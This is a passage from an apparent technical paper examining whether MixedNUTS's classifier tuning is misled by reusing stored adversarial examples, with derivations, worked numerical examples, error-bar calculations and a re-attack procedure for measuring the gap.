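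The figure would be about 3 for 512 independent options, but the settings in a grid search are not independent. They all use the same images and stored perturbations, so neighbouring settings probably have similar gaps. Smith and Winkler show why similar errors reduce the overestimate, using two equally good options whose estimates are each too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the analyst picks an option whose estimate is too high. If the errors always match, the chosen estimate is too high only half the time and is correct on average.

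An error that is the same for every setting doesn't affect which one is chosen. If all 512 gaps were 17 points, S would rank the settings exactly as T does, and the regret would be zero. The choice can be wrong only if the gaps differ between settings, and one new attack on the winner measures only one gap. The regret bound can therefore be far too pessimistic. For the regret to reach the full 17 points in the example, some other setting would need both an S and a T of 50.

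Smith and Winkler's analyst starts with estimates that are correct on average, so the bias comes entirely from the selection. In Algorithm 1, however, S is already too low, or at best correct, before selection, and choosing the lowest S tends to make the error at the selected setting larger still. Smith and Winkler suggest using Bayesian methods to combine each estimate with a prior expectation, which requires some knowledge of how large the errors usually are. A designer who can run one more attack can measure the error at the selected setting directly.

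### The same prediction with a different worst perturbation

The threshold depends on the order of the perturbations that leave the margin positive. Bai and colleagues expected the mismatch to be harmless because the predicted class doesn't change, but an unchanged class determines only which perturbations make the margin negative, not how the others are ordered.

Suppose an attacker can choose between two perturbations of an image whose correct class is the first of three. Perturbation A gives the logits (2, 1, 1) and perturbation B gives (2, 1.2, −1). The transformation doubles every logit.

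| | Logits | Margin before doubling | Margin after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation A | (2, 1, 1) | 0.364 | 0.680 |
| Perturbation B | (2, 1.2, −1) | 0.367 | 0.663 |

The first class wins in all four cases. Before doubling, A gives the lower margin, so an attack on the original model stores A. After doubling, B gives the lower margin, and the margin at the stored example is 0.017 above the minimum.

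The order changes because the softmax divides by the sum over all classes. Under A, two rival classes each have a sizable probability, and the nearest is 1 below the winner. Under B, the nearest rival is only 0.8 below the winner, and the other has little probability. Doubling the logits shrinks the rivals' probabilities, so the number of rivals matters less and the distance to the nearest one matters more, which favors A.

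An error of 0.017 is enough to make the mixture misclassify an example. A designer who sees only A might set the threshold at 0.680, which gives α = 0.595. If the attacker then uses B and the fooled standard classifier puts all its probability on the second class, the mixture assigns a probability of 0.494 to the correct class and 0.505 to the second class.

MixedNUTS normalises the logits before the attack, which would remove the reversal in this pair, so B would give the lower margin both before and after doubling. But normalisation doesn't prevent reversals in general. For example, the four-class logits (1.05, 0.30, 0.30, −1.65) and (1.29, 0.67, −0.98, −0.98) both have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of almost exactly one. Their margins are 0.262 and 0.265, but tripling the logits changes the margins to 0.739 and 0.729, which reverses their order.

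With only two classes, scaling cannot change the order. The margin then depends only on the difference d between the two logits, through the formula

margin = (e^d − 1)/(e^d + 1)

which always rises with d. Doubling the logits doubles every d, so the perturbation with the smallest d before doubling still has the smallest d afterwards. The stored perturbation remains the worst one, and the surrogate is exact. More generally, the surrogate is exact whenever the new margin is an increasing function of the old one. Raising each logit to a power can violate this even with two classes. The logits (3, 2.1) are closer together than (2, 1), but after squaring the differences are 4.59 and 3.

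### How the gap grows with distance from the proxy

If the transformation barely changes the proxy, the stored perturbations should be nearly right. Under strong conditions, halving the change in the parameters cuts the error to about a quarter.

Let f(θ, δ) be the loss on an image when the parameters are θ and the perturbation is δ. A higher loss means a more successful attack. The worst-case loss at θ is the maximum of f(θ, δ) over the allowed δ. Let θ₀ be the proxy's parameters and δ₀ the allowed perturbation that maximizes the loss at θ₀. The surrogate loss at new parameters θ is f(θ, δ₀), which never exceeds the worst-case loss at θ.

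Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, state Danskin's theorem as the rule that the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient of the original function at the point where the maximum occurs. When the worst perturbation is unique and the gradient is continuous, the worst-case loss therefore has the same slope at θ₀ as the surrogate, which is f with δ₀ held fixed. The two also have the same value at θ₀, so any gap between them comes from their curvature.

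Suppose the loss is f(θ, δ) = 2θδ − δ², with θ and δ both between −1 and 1. The worst perturbation is δ = θ, which gives a worst-case loss of θ². With the proxy at θ₀ = 0.2, the surrogate fixes δ at 0.2 and equals 0.4θ − 0.04. At θ = 0.3, the worst-case loss is 0.09 and the surrogate is 0.08, a gap of 0.01. At θ = 0.4, the worst-case loss is 0.16 and the surrogate is 0.12, a gap of 0.04. Doubling the distance from the proxy, from 0.1 to 0.2, makes the gap four times as large.

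A general bound requires the loss to be smooth, and strongly concave in δ. Smoothness means that the gradient changes by at most ℓ times the distance moved. Strong concavity means that, for each θ, the loss forms a single hill in δ that curves downwards at a rate of at least μ in every direction. *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization* (2024) proves that the worst perturbation then moves by at most κ = ℓ/μ times the change in the parameters. This holds even when the maximum lies on the edge of the allowed region, as it often does when the attacker has a perturbation limit. *Group-Structured Adversarial Training* (2021) proves a similar result for adversarial training.

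The rest of the proof is short. Let δ₁ be the worst perturbation at θ, and let d be the distance from θ₀ to θ. The gap is f(θ, δ₁) − f(θ, δ₀). Because δ₀ is the worst perturbation at θ₀, f(θ₀, δ₀) − f(θ₀, δ₁) is at least zero, and adding it gives

gap ≤ [f(θ, δ₁) − f(θ₀, δ₁)] − [f(θ, δ₀) − f(θ₀, δ₀)]

Each bracket is the change in loss as the parameters move from θ₀ to θ while the perturbation stays fixed. By smoothness, the rates of change in the two brackets differ by at most ℓ times the distance between δ₁ and δ₀, which is at most κd. Over a distance d, this adds up to

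gap ≤ ℓκd²

Neural networks do not satisfy these conditions. Strong concavity allows the loss only one peak, but Mądry and colleagues found many when they restarted PGD from random points around the same image. The peaks were about as far apart as random points in the allowed region, with lower loss between them, and their heights were very similar even across 100,000 restarts. An attack on the proxy therefore finds one of many perturbations with nearly equal loss, and a small change in the parameters can give a distant one the highest loss, much as doubling the logits did with A and B.

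When two perturbations tie, the gap can grow in proportion to the distance instead of its square. Let f(θ, δ) = θδ, where δ is either −1 or 1. The worst-case loss is |θ|, and at θ₀ = 0 both perturbations give zero. If the attack stores δ = 1, the surrogate at θ = −0.1 is −0.1 while the worst-case loss is 0.1. The gap is 0.2, and it doubles to 0.4 at θ = −0.2.

Ties also cause problems in adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues state, as a corollary of Danskin's theorem, that a small step against the gradient at any worst perturbation lowers the worst-case loss. The tied example contradicts this, because with δ = 1 at θ = 0 such a step makes θ negative and raises the worst-case loss, |θ|. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the same failure, in which an update based on one worst-case example can raise the loss at the new worst case.

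Changing the attacker can make the loss strongly concave. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) replaces the fixed perturbation limit with a penalty that grows with the size of the change. If the loss is smooth and the penalty is large enough, the penalty's curvature outweighs the network's and leaves a single peak. But the theorem then applies to an attacker who is penalized for each change, while AutoAttack and the MixedNUTS constraint allow any change within a fixed limit without penalty.

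Real attacks also miss the maximum, so the gap may not be zero even at the proxy. Liang and colleagues give the example of a one-unit network with the loss max(θx, 0)², where the attacker chooses x between −1 and 1. At θ = 1, the worst choice is x = 1, which gives a loss of 1. But the gradient is zero at x = 0, so a gradient-based attack that starts there stays there. If x = 0 is then stored as the adversarial example, the surrogate loss is zero for every θ.

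The grid search also covers settings far from the proxy. Because MixedNUTS always applies GELU, no setting reproduces the proxy exactly. The closest settings have s = 1, p = 1 and a large positive c, which moves the logits into the range where GELU is almost a straight line. The tuned CIFAR-100 model has p = 3.57 and c = −2.14. A bound that grows with the square of the distance gives little information that far from the proxy, even if the other conditions hold.

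Small errors in the margins can also become large errors in the objective. If no stored margin exceeds the true minimum by more than e, the threshold q is too high by at most e, so the objective gap is at most the share of clean mistakes with margins between q − e and q. That share can be large if many margins are close to the threshold, and MixedNUTS is designed to push the margins of doubtful answers towards zero. On CIFAR-100 the threshold was only 0.0142, and half of the clean mistakes had margins below it. Since the new threshold could not be negative, the whole 16.7-point rise came from lowering the threshold by less than 0.0142.

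## Measuring the gap by attacking the tuned classifier

One more attack is enough to measure the objective gap at the parameters that Algorithm 1 returned. The designer freezes those parameters, attacks the resulting classifier and recomputes the objective on the same images. For MixedNUTS, this should take about as long as the original attack.

### The procedure

1. Freeze s, p and c at the chosen values, and record α and the surrogate objective.
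2. Run minimum-margin AutoAttack on the transformed robust classifier, using the original tuning images.
3. For each image, compute the transformed classifier's margin under both the stored perturbation and the new one, and keep the lower margin.
4. Find the new bottom quantile of these margins, and count the clean mistakes at or above it. Their share is the re-attacked objective.
5. Count how many attacked answers still reach the old threshold.
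6. Run the grid search again on the new examples, and compare its choice with the frozen setting.

We do not need to recompute the margins of the clean images, because they depend only on s, p and c, which have not changed. The objective can therefore rise only because the threshold has fallen.

The re-attacked objective shows how much clean accuracy is lost by raising α to meet the retention target again. If α stays at its old value, the count in step 5 shows how much robustness is lost.

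Repeating the grid search on the new examples gives a re-attacked objective only for the frozen setting, because the examples target that setting. If the search picks a different setting, its objective is again a surrogate, and the designer has to attack that setting too before trusting the number.

An attack on the whole mixture tests whether the deployed system is as robust as intended, but it does not give the value of the objective, which depends on the robust classifier's margins. A designer who wants to know whether the system works and whether the tuning was misled needs both attacks.

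### The MixedNUTS result

In Appendix D.9 of their paper, Bai and colleagues ran this test on the CIFAR-100 model, with s = 0.612, p = 3.57 and c = −2.14. They said in advance that if the two objectives were close, the mismatch would be small and benign. The objective was 50.0% on the stored examples and 66.7% on the new ones. They concluded that the mismatch exists but Algorithm 1 can still effectively decrease the true objective.

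The robust classifier misclassifies about 248 of every 1,000 clean images. On the stored examples, about 124 of these mistakes were too confident for the standard classifier to correct. After the new attack, the number was about 165.

The appendix leaves out several results that would help interpret this rise. Bai and colleagues ran Algorithm 1 again on the new examples, but they report only the objective at the old parameters, not the new optimum or the parameters that achieve it. The new optimum would show whether the search now selects another setting, and could tighten the 16.7-point bound on the regret. They also don't report the objective after a new attack on a mixture without the transformation, so the test does not show how far Algorithm 1 lowered the objective from its starting value.

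They did not repeat the test on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, where the result could be quite different. The tuned α is 0.999 on CIFAR-10 and 0.997 on ImageNet, so the thresholds are about 0.001 and 0.003, well below the 0.014 for CIFAR-100.

The test attacks only the transformed robust classifier. Bai and colleagues attacked the full mixture in their main experiments, but they used the original α. Nobody has published the mixture's accuracy at the α that the new examples would require.

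### What the gap costs in clean accuracy

We can estimate this loss in accuracy from the published figures. Bai and colleagues do not report the estimate below.

The robust classifier is wrong on 24.78% of clean CIFAR-100 images. The standard classifier's clean accuracy is 16.16 points higher. If the standard classifier is right wherever the robust one is, it is also right on about 65% (16.16/24.78) of the robust classifier's mistakes. The standard classifier can correct only the mistakes whose margins are below the threshold.

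| | Stored examples | New examples |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| Mistakes below the threshold, as a share of all images | 12.39% | 8.25% |
| Corrected by the standard classifier | 8.08% | 5.38% |
| Predicted clean accuracy | 83.30% | 80.60% |

Raising α to restore the retention target lowers predicted clean accuracy by 2.7 points. The mixture would still be 5.4 points more accurate on clean inputs than the robust classifier alone, down from the 8.1 points predicted from the stored examples. Clean accuracy measured before raising α was 83.08%, slightly below the prediction, so the accuracy afterward might be closer to 80.4%.

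The calculation assumes that the standard classifier's accuracy does not depend on the robust classifier's margin. The robust classifier's mistakes that matter have margins between the old and new thresholds, and the standard classifier may do better or worse on those than its average of 65%. If it were right on all of them, the loss would be 4.1 points.

### Checking the robustness target

A designer who keeps the original α should look at robust accuracy instead. Bai and colleagues' evaluation code uses 10,000 images for each CIFAR benchmark and 5,000 for ImageNet, so the published percentages can be converted to image counts. The retention target allows the mixture to lose 1.5% of the robust classifier's correct answers under attack on the CIFAR benchmarks and 1.0% on ImageNet.

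| Benchmark | Implied target | Measured | Shortfall in points | Answers it may lose | Answers it lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.00% | 69.71% | 0.29 | 107 | 136 |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.03% | 41.80% | 0.23 | 64 | 87 |
| ImageNet | 58.96% | 58.50% | 0.46 | 30 | 53 |

The mixture misses the target on all three benchmarks. On ImageNet, robust accuracy falls from 59.56% to 58.50%, a relative loss of 1.78%. Bai and colleagues give the relative loss as 0.98%, which would just meet the target, but the 2.62% rise in the error rate that they report elsewhere is consistent with a loss of 1.78%.

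All three shortfalls look like noise, because each is smaller than one standard error, the typical size of a chance error. For a robust accuracy r measured on n images, the standard error is √(r(1 − r)/n), which gives 0.46 points on CIFAR-10, 0.49 on CIFAR-100 and 0.70 on ImageNet.

That comparison is too lenient. If the designer tests both models on the same images, an unusually hard set lowers both scores, and most of that effect cancels in the comparison. A paired comparison accounts for this by counting only the images on which the two models differ.

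Suppose that on CIFAR-100 the attack fools the mixture on 87 images that the robust classifier still classifies correctly, and that the reverse never happens. The standard error of the difference is then about √87, or 9 images. The mixture lost 23 more correct answers than the target allows, which is 2.5 standard errors. The same calculation gives 2.5 standard errors on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on ImageNet.

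The mixture can also survive on images where the robust classifier fails, because an attacker may not find a single perturbation that defeats both components. If this happened on 50 images, the attack would have to defeat the mixture on 137 images where the robust classifier survived to produce the same net loss of 87. The standard error would rise to about 14 images, and the CIFAR-100 shortfall would be only 1.7 standard errors. The published accuracies give only the net loss, but a designer who saves the result for each image can count both kinds of disagreement.

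### A threshold that rests on six or seven images

Chance error comes from the threshold as well as the test images, because on CIFAR-100 the threshold depends on only the lowest six or seven of about 430 margins.

Across samples of 1,000 images, the number of surviving images below the true 1.5% quantile would vary with a standard deviation of about 2.5. A threshold that retains 98.5% of the correct answers on the tuning images could easily retain 97.9% or 99.1% on images in general. That is an error of about 0.25 points of robust accuracy, slightly more than the CIFAR-100 shortfall.

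The next table compares the shortfalls with the different errors, all in percentage points. The paired column assumes that the mixture fails wherever the robust classifier fails.

| Benchmark | Shortfall | Error of a single robust accuracy | Error of the paired difference | Error from estimating the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
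| ImageNet | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.25 |

On the CIFAR benchmarks, an unlucky choice of tuning images could explain the whole shortfall, even if every stored perturbation were exactly right. The ImageNet shortfall is harder to explain this way, because it is almost twice the threshold error. All three results also fall below the target. If each were equally likely to land above or below it, all three would land below it one time in eight. The true probability is probably a little lower, because the margin threshold is conservative and should tend to leave the mixture above its target.

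Running the final attack on the tuning images can separate the two explanations. The threshold is set to keep 98.5% of the correct answers on those images, so an unlucky sample cannot cause a shortfall there. If the mixture loses more than 1.5% of them, the final attack must have found more damaging perturbations than the stored ones.

The published figures nearly provide this test. Bai and colleagues report that the CIFAR-10 mixture scored 69.2% under attack on its 1,000 tuning images, and that the robust classifier scored 71.4% on a set of 1,000 images. If the two sets are the same, the mixture lost 22 correct answers, when the target was a loss of at most 10 or 11. On CIFAR-100, the scores are 41.6% and 43.0%, which would be a loss of 14 when the target was at most six. These losses would suggest that the borrowed perturbations, rather than chance, were responsible. But Bai and colleagues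 do not say that the sets are the same, and on ImageNet they almost certainly differ, since the mixture's 60.8% is well above the robust classifier's 57.5%.

It may seem odd that the objective rose by 16.7 points when the mixture missed its robustness target by only a fraction of a point. A few invented margins show how both can happen. Suppose that 430 answers survive the attack and that the seven lowest stored margins are

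0.0005, 0.001, 0.002, 0.004, 0.007, 0.010 and 0.0142.

The threshold is the seventh-lowest margin, 0.0142, and six answers are below it. Suppose a new attack pushes two larger margins almost to zero. Eight answers are now below the old threshold, and the retained share falls only from 98.6% to 98.1%. But the seventh-lowest margin is now 0.007, so the threshold has halved. Every clean mistake with a margin between 0.007 and 0.0142 is now too confident to correct.

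MixedNUTS has many clean mistakes with margins that small, so a couple of attacked images can decide the fate of dozens of clean ones.

### Putting an error bar on the gap

The rise from 50.0% to 66.7% also comes from a limited sample of about 248 clean mistakes, so each percentage has a standard error of roughly 3 points. If the two objectives were measured on separate sets of images, the difference would have a standard error of 4.4 points.

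They come from the same clean mistakes, so a paired comparison applies here too. Lowering the threshold makes some correctable mistakes uncorrectable, and never the reverse. About 41 of the 248 mistakes changed in this way, which gives a standard error of 2.4 points. By this measure, the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

This error bar treats the two thresholds as exact, although they are the least reliable numbers in the calculation. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, can account for their uncertainty too.

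The designer draws 1,000 images at random, with replacement, from the original 1,000. Each image keeps its clean logits, its logits under the stored perturbation and its logits under the new one. From this resample, the designer computes both thresholds, both objectives and the gap. The designer repeats this a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the gaps as an approximate confidence interval. The resampling requires no further attacks or passes through a network.

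Keeping each image's data together preserves the pairing. The designer should also resample from all 1,000 images, rather than separately from the surviving answers and the clean mistakes, because the sizes of these two groups would also vary in a new sample.

The bootstrap cannot produce margins that the original sample lacks. With six or seven images in the tail, the threshold in nearly every resample will be one of perhaps a dozen observed values, so the interval may be too narrow. It also makes sense to compare the lowest 20 margins before and after the new attack, to see whether two or three images account for the whole change in the threshold.

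Attacking more images would help more than using better statistics. At the reported speed, attacking all 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images would take a little over ten hours on one graphics card. About 64 surviving answers would then lie below the threshold, and the error in the retained share would fall from 0.6 to 0.2 percentage points. But no test images would remain for an independent evaluation.

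The designer can also repeat the grid search on each resample to see whether the chosen setting changes. Each search takes less than ten seconds, so 1,000 repetitions would take under three hours. The choice could well change between resamples on CIFAR-100, where several quite different settings have similar objective values. If it does, attacking only the original choice would provide little information about the other settings.

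### Whether the new attack is strong enough

If the new attack is too weak to find the perturbations that lower the margin most, the measured gap will be too small, even with a larger sample. This is a particular risk with MixedNUTS because the tuned model is harder to attack than the proxy model.

The nearly flat clamp hinders a gradient attack. The mixture as a whole adds another obstacle, because the standard classifier's predicted class does not change smoothly with the image and so provides no useful gradient.

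Bai and colleagues therefore gave the attacker a smoother substitute mixture. It uses the standard classifier's ordinary probabilities and replaces 90% of the transformed robust classifier's contribution with the original's. The attacker follows the substitute's gradients but has to fool the real mixture.

With this help, the attack reduced the CIFAR-100 mixture's accuracy to 41.80%. When the substitute used only the transformed robust classifier, accuracy under attack was 42.97%. The difference, 117 images out of 10,000, determines whether the mixture meets the robustness target of 42.03%. Because 42.97% is also above the robust classifier's own 42.67%, a designer who relied on the weaker attack would have concluded that mixing in a fragile model had made the system slightly more robust.

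In the weaker attack, AutoAttack's gradient-free component, Square, defeated the mixture on 12 images that the gradient-based components had missed, which suggests that something was wrong with the gradients. The stronger attack showed that the gradient-based components had missed at least 129 vulnerable images, so Square had found no more than about a tenth of them. In the stronger attack, Square found no additional images. This is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that no vulnerable images remain, because Square can miss most of them.

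As a further check, Bai and colleagues got around the flat gradients another way, by computing the attack's loss from the real mixture's outputs and choosing each next step with the substitute's gradients. Accuracy under this attack was 70.08% on CIFAR-10, 41.91% on CIFAR-100 and 58.62% on ImageNet. These figures match the main results or exceed them by at most 0.4 points.

These precautions apply to the attack on the mixture, but Appendix D.9 does not mention any for the re-attack on the transformed robust classifier, which has the same clamp. Flat gradients may also explain why the transformed classifier was correct on four more images under AutoAttack than the proxy model was. The true re-attacked objective may therefore be above 66.7%.

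RobustBench lists a close parallel in MeanSparse, an operation that developers add to a trained robust classifier. Adding it to the CIFAR-100 robust classifier that MixedNUTS uses appeared to raise robust accuracy from 42.67% to 44.78%. An attack that replaced the operation's gradient with a more useful approximation lowered the figure to 42.25%, below the original 42.67%. On CIFAR-10, according to RobustBench, the same kind of attack lowered robust accuracy from 72.08% to 68.94% for one MeanSparse model and from 75.28% to 73.10% for another, which had been the most robust model in Bunzel's comparison. Both ended up less robust than the models they were built from.

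The stored examples are still useful alongside a stronger attack. RobustBench also lists a defence that adds a neural ODE, a layer whose output is the solution of a differential equation, to an existing CIFAR-10 model. Running AutoAttack directly on the defended model gave a robust accuracy of 71.28%, which fell to 64.20% when the evaluators added examples made for the original model. Step 3 uses both because the added examples exposed errors that the direct attack missed.

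#### False robustness from confidence

Changing a model's confidence can be enough to make an attack fail. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* shows this with a text classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Multiplying its logits by a large constant raised its average confidence on clean reviews from 97.08% to 99.98%.

Clean accuracy stayed at 88.96%, because scaling every logit equally never changes the model's answer. But accuracy rose from 20.42% to 59.29% under a word-substitution attack, and from 20.11% to 65.60% under a character-level attack. The model was no more robust, since any altered review that fooled the original model would also fool the scaled one. Accuracy rose because the attacks had become worse at finding such reviews.

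These attacks fail because a model that is nearly certain of every prediction gives almost the same probabilities whatever the attacker tries, so the attacker has little indication of which changes are promising. Black-box attacks that rely on the output probabilities have the same problem as gradient attacks, so a gradient-free attack is not always an independent check.

MixedNUTS's transformation can have a similar effect because it stretches high logits so much. Multiplying all the logits by a constant does not change AutoAttack's ratio-based loss, but the clamp and the power change large and small logits by different factors, which the ratio does not cancel.

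*Extreme Miscalibration* recommends rescaling the logits when testing a model, so that the attacker can search effectively. In a mixed classifier, the designer must rescale them only during the search, because the margin in the objective must come from the transformed logits.

#### Stronger general-purpose attacks

Even for models without such obstacles, the choice of attack can greatly affect the measured robust accuracy. Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on 49 published defences and, for all but one, measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight.

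AutoAttack's components are not the strongest possible attacks on every model either. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris et al., 2025) tuned an attack separately for each target model, choosing its loss function, optimiser and step-size schedule. The tuned attack beat the better of two APGD attacks on seven of nine robust CIFAR-10 models and on all three ImageNet models. Tuning one configuration took about four and a half minutes. This result matters for the re-attack because minimum-margin AutoAttack uses only APGD.

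There seems to be less room to improve on the full AutoAttack. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) built sets of complementary attacks and tested them on 13 models that they had not used to design the sets. At the usual limit on the change to each pixel, the largest set matched or beat AutoAttack on only five of the 13. AutoAttack was slightly stronger on average, leaving robust accuracy 0.2 points lower. It used at most 6,691 passes through the model per image, compared with a budget of 12,000 for the new set.

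A MixedNUTS designer should deal with the flat gradients before adding more attacks. Using the smoother substitute lowered measured robustness by 1.17 points, far more than switching to another general-purpose attack would be likely to. Scionis and colleagues warn that their attacks, which all rely on gradients, do not faithfully test defences with non-differentiable parts. Their attacks also look for the smallest change that alters the answer, so a designer would have to adapt them to look for the lowest margin within a fixed limit.

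Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a model as soon as an attack that uses little computation shows that it is not good enough, because more computation can only make the model look weaker. The same suggestion applies here if the designer keeps the lowest margin found for each image, since continuing the attack can then raise the re-attacked objective but never lower it. A designer who would reject any setting above 60% could stop once the objective passed that figure. An objective of 55% would not justify stopping, because a longer or better attack might still raise it.

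## Deciding whether the mismatch is benign

A large objective gap does not prove that the tuning failed. Bai and colleagues expected the mismatch to be "benign", but the word could mean any of three things:

- **Close values.** The surrogate and re-attacked objectives are nearly equal at the chosen setting.
- **Same ranking.** The two objectives put the candidate settings in the same order, even if their values differ.
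- **Better than untuned.** The chosen setting beats the mixture without tuning, even if another setting would be better still.

Bai and colleagues set out to test whether the values are close, but they concluded that Algorithm 1 still lowers the true objective, which is a claim that the tuned mixture does better than the untuned one.

The invented cases below show how one of these properties can hold without another. Each case has an untuned baseline and two tuned settings, A and B. S is the surrogate objective, T is the re-attacked objective, and lower is better for both. Tuning always selects A because its S is 50, which is lower than B's.

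| Case | Baseline | A: S, T | B: S, T | Close values | Same ranking of A and B | A beats baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 50, 52 | 51, 51 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | 80 | 50, 67 | 55, 72 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 80 | 50, 67 | 55, 58 | No | No | Yes |
| 4 | 60 | 50, 67 | 55, 72 | No | Yes | No |

In case 1 the ranking is wrong, but the mistake loses only one point. In case 2 the values are far apart, but A is still the right choice. In case 3, B would have been 9 points better, although A improves on the baseline by 13. Case 4 is the worrying one, because the designer would have done better not to tune at all, even though both objectives rank A above B.

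### The untuned baseline

The objective gap measures how close the two values are, but a gap of 17 points is hard to judge without knowing how much the tuning was supposed to improve the objective. To find that out, the designer needs the untuned mixture's objective, which they can get without another attack.

With s = 1, p = 1, c = 0 and no clamp, the transformation leaves the normalised logits unchanged, so the transformed robust classifier is the proxy model. The stored examples target that model, so the surrogate and re-attacked objectives are equal at this setting. The designer computes their shared value by applying lines 9 and 10 of Algorithm 1 to the saved logits, then compares it with the re-attacked objective at the chosen setting. If the chosen setting has the lower objective, tuning helped.

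This baseline is not on the MixedNUTS grid, so the designer has to compute it separately. Bai and colleagues ran Algorithm 1 at this setting to choose a mixing weight for the smoother substitute that guides their attack. Line 10 of the algorithm would have produced the baseline objective, but they do not report the value.

The comparison is fair only if the attacks on the two models are equally strong. The re-attack tests the tuned model on two perturbations per image, the stored one and a new one, while the baseline is tested only on the stored one. The designer can correct this by also computing the proxy's margins on the new images, using logits that the re-attack has already produced. Flat gradients bias the comparison in the tuned model's favor, because they make it harder to attack than the proxy. If the tuned model's advantage is only a point or two, a weak attack could be the reason.

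The baseline also gives the gap a scale. The share of the promised improvement that survives the new attack is

(baseline − T)/(baseline − S)

In case 2, tuning should have lowered the objective by 30 points but lowered it by 13, which is 43% of the expected drop. In case 1, it lowered the objective by 28 of the expected 30 points. In case 4, the percentage is negative because the objective rose by 7 points when it should have fallen by 10.

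### Testing the ranking

To test the ranking, the designer can draw a dozen grid settings at random, run a new attack on each, and compute a rank correlation between S and T, such as Kendall's tau. Tau is the number of pairs of settings that the two objectives put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Twelve settings make 66 pairs, and if 59 are in the same order and 7 are in opposite orders, tau is 0.79.

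At the speeds reported for MixedNUTS, twelve attacks would take about 12.5 hours on CIFAR-100 and 34 hours on ImageNet. Using 300 images would cut the CIFAR-100 time to under four hours, but each threshold would then depend on about two images. Twelve settings can only show whether a strong relationship exists. For two unrelated rankings of twelve items, Kendall's tau has a standard deviation of 0.22, so a value above 0.45 is unlikely to be chance, but twelve settings are too few to distinguish 0.6 from 0.8 reliably.

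Researchers who design robust networks have run similar comparisons because they also want to rank candidates with an attack that takes little compute. *Discovering Robust Convolutional Architecture at Targeted Capacity* (2020) reports correlations above 0.8 between results under the fast gradient sign method and under PGD for 200 randomly sampled architectures. The correlation was weaker with a different measure, the distance an attack must move an image to fool the model.

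Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023), in *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, built a collection of 19,208 training configurations and compared adversarial training that used fewer PGD steps with training that used 20. Errors from 5-step or 10-step training always had a correlation above 80% with errors from 20-step training. With a single step, the correlation stayed above 95% on ImageNet but fell as low as 53% elsewhere, mainly for errors under attack at larger perturbation limits. *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies* (2023) found a similar decline for 15 quick scores meant to predict a network's quality without full training. The scores tracked accuracy under the fast gradient sign method best, under PGD less well and under APGD least well. A designer should therefore use the strongest practical attack when testing a ranking.

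These correlations are encouraging, but the low-compute attacks of Mendes and colleagues still targeted each candidate itself. The surrogate objective uses examples made for another model, which can distort a ranking much more. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 network at 15 learning rates, from 0.0001 to 0.4. They tested it on examples transferred from ten other networks, and also with Square, which searches for a perturbation by querying the network under attack. Accuracy on the transferred examples fell from 48% at the lowest learning rate to 0% at the highest, while accuracy under Square rose from 13% to 26%. The Spearman rank correlation between the two accuracies across the 15 settings, calculated from their published figures, is about −0.93.

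A designer who tuned on the transferred examples would choose a learning rate of 0.0002 and get 15% under Square, when another learning rate would have given 29%. Such a complete reversal seems unlikely with MixedNUTS, because it changes only how it processes one network's logits, whereas each learning rate produces a different network. It would still be unwise to assume the ranking holds without testing it.

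A random dozen settings can also miss the ones that matter. According to *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024), rankings of network architectures by clean and by robust accuracy agreed well among the weaker candidates but differed among the stronger ones. Tuning selects from the top of the ranking, and a random dozen out of 512 settings has only about a 21% chance of including any of the ten best. The designer should therefore also re-attack the top setting and a few ranked just below it, and check their order separately.

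### The verdict on MixedNUTS

The values are not close in MixedNUTS, and nobody has tested the ranking, because Bai and colleagues re-attacked only one setting. The argument that the mismatch is benign relies on the finished system's performance. In a test on 1,000 CIFAR-100 images, the tuned mixture scored 82.8% on clean images and 41.6% under attack, compared with 77.6% and 39.9% for a mixture without the nonlinear transformation.

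Neither objective is used to calculate these scores, so an error in the surrogate cannot distort them. The 1,000 images appear to be the ones used for tuning, but accuracy was slightly higher on the remaining images. Bai and colleagues also report that the tuned mixture had higher clean and robust accuracy than the untransformed one on all three benchmarks.

The clean advantage of 52 images is much more convincing than the robust advantage of 17. If the two mixtures differed on 100 attacked images, the standard error of the difference would be 10 images, so an advantage of 17 could be due to chance. But the untransformed mixture would have to give more weight to the robust classifier to match the 41.6% robust accuracy, which would lower its clean accuracy further. A comparison at equal robustness would probably show a clean advantage of more than 5.2 points.

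These scores also give a rough estimate of the missing baseline objective. The two component classifiers differ by 16.16 points of clean accuracy. The untransformed mixture gained about 2.4 of those points, or 15%, so its objective was about 85% by the formula in Theorem 4.4. It kept only 93% of the robust classifier's correct answers under attack. Meeting the 98.5% target would require a lower threshold, which could only raise the objective.

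By this estimate, the tuned setting's 66.7% is an improvement. The expected reduction from tuning was at least 35 points, and the actual reduction was at least 18, a little over half. Even with a baseline of 100%, the highest possible, the actual reduction would be only two-thirds of the expected one.

The estimate combines accuracies from 10,000 images with one from 1,000, but only a large sampling error would overturn it. For the baseline objective to be as low as 66.7%, the robust classifier would have to be right on only about 71% of the 1,000 images. The comparison is also uncertain because the untransformed mixture may have used raw logits. Normalisation helps slightly, so the proxy setting could have a somewhat lower objective. The re-attack may also have been too weak, in which case the tuned setting's true objective is above 66.7%.

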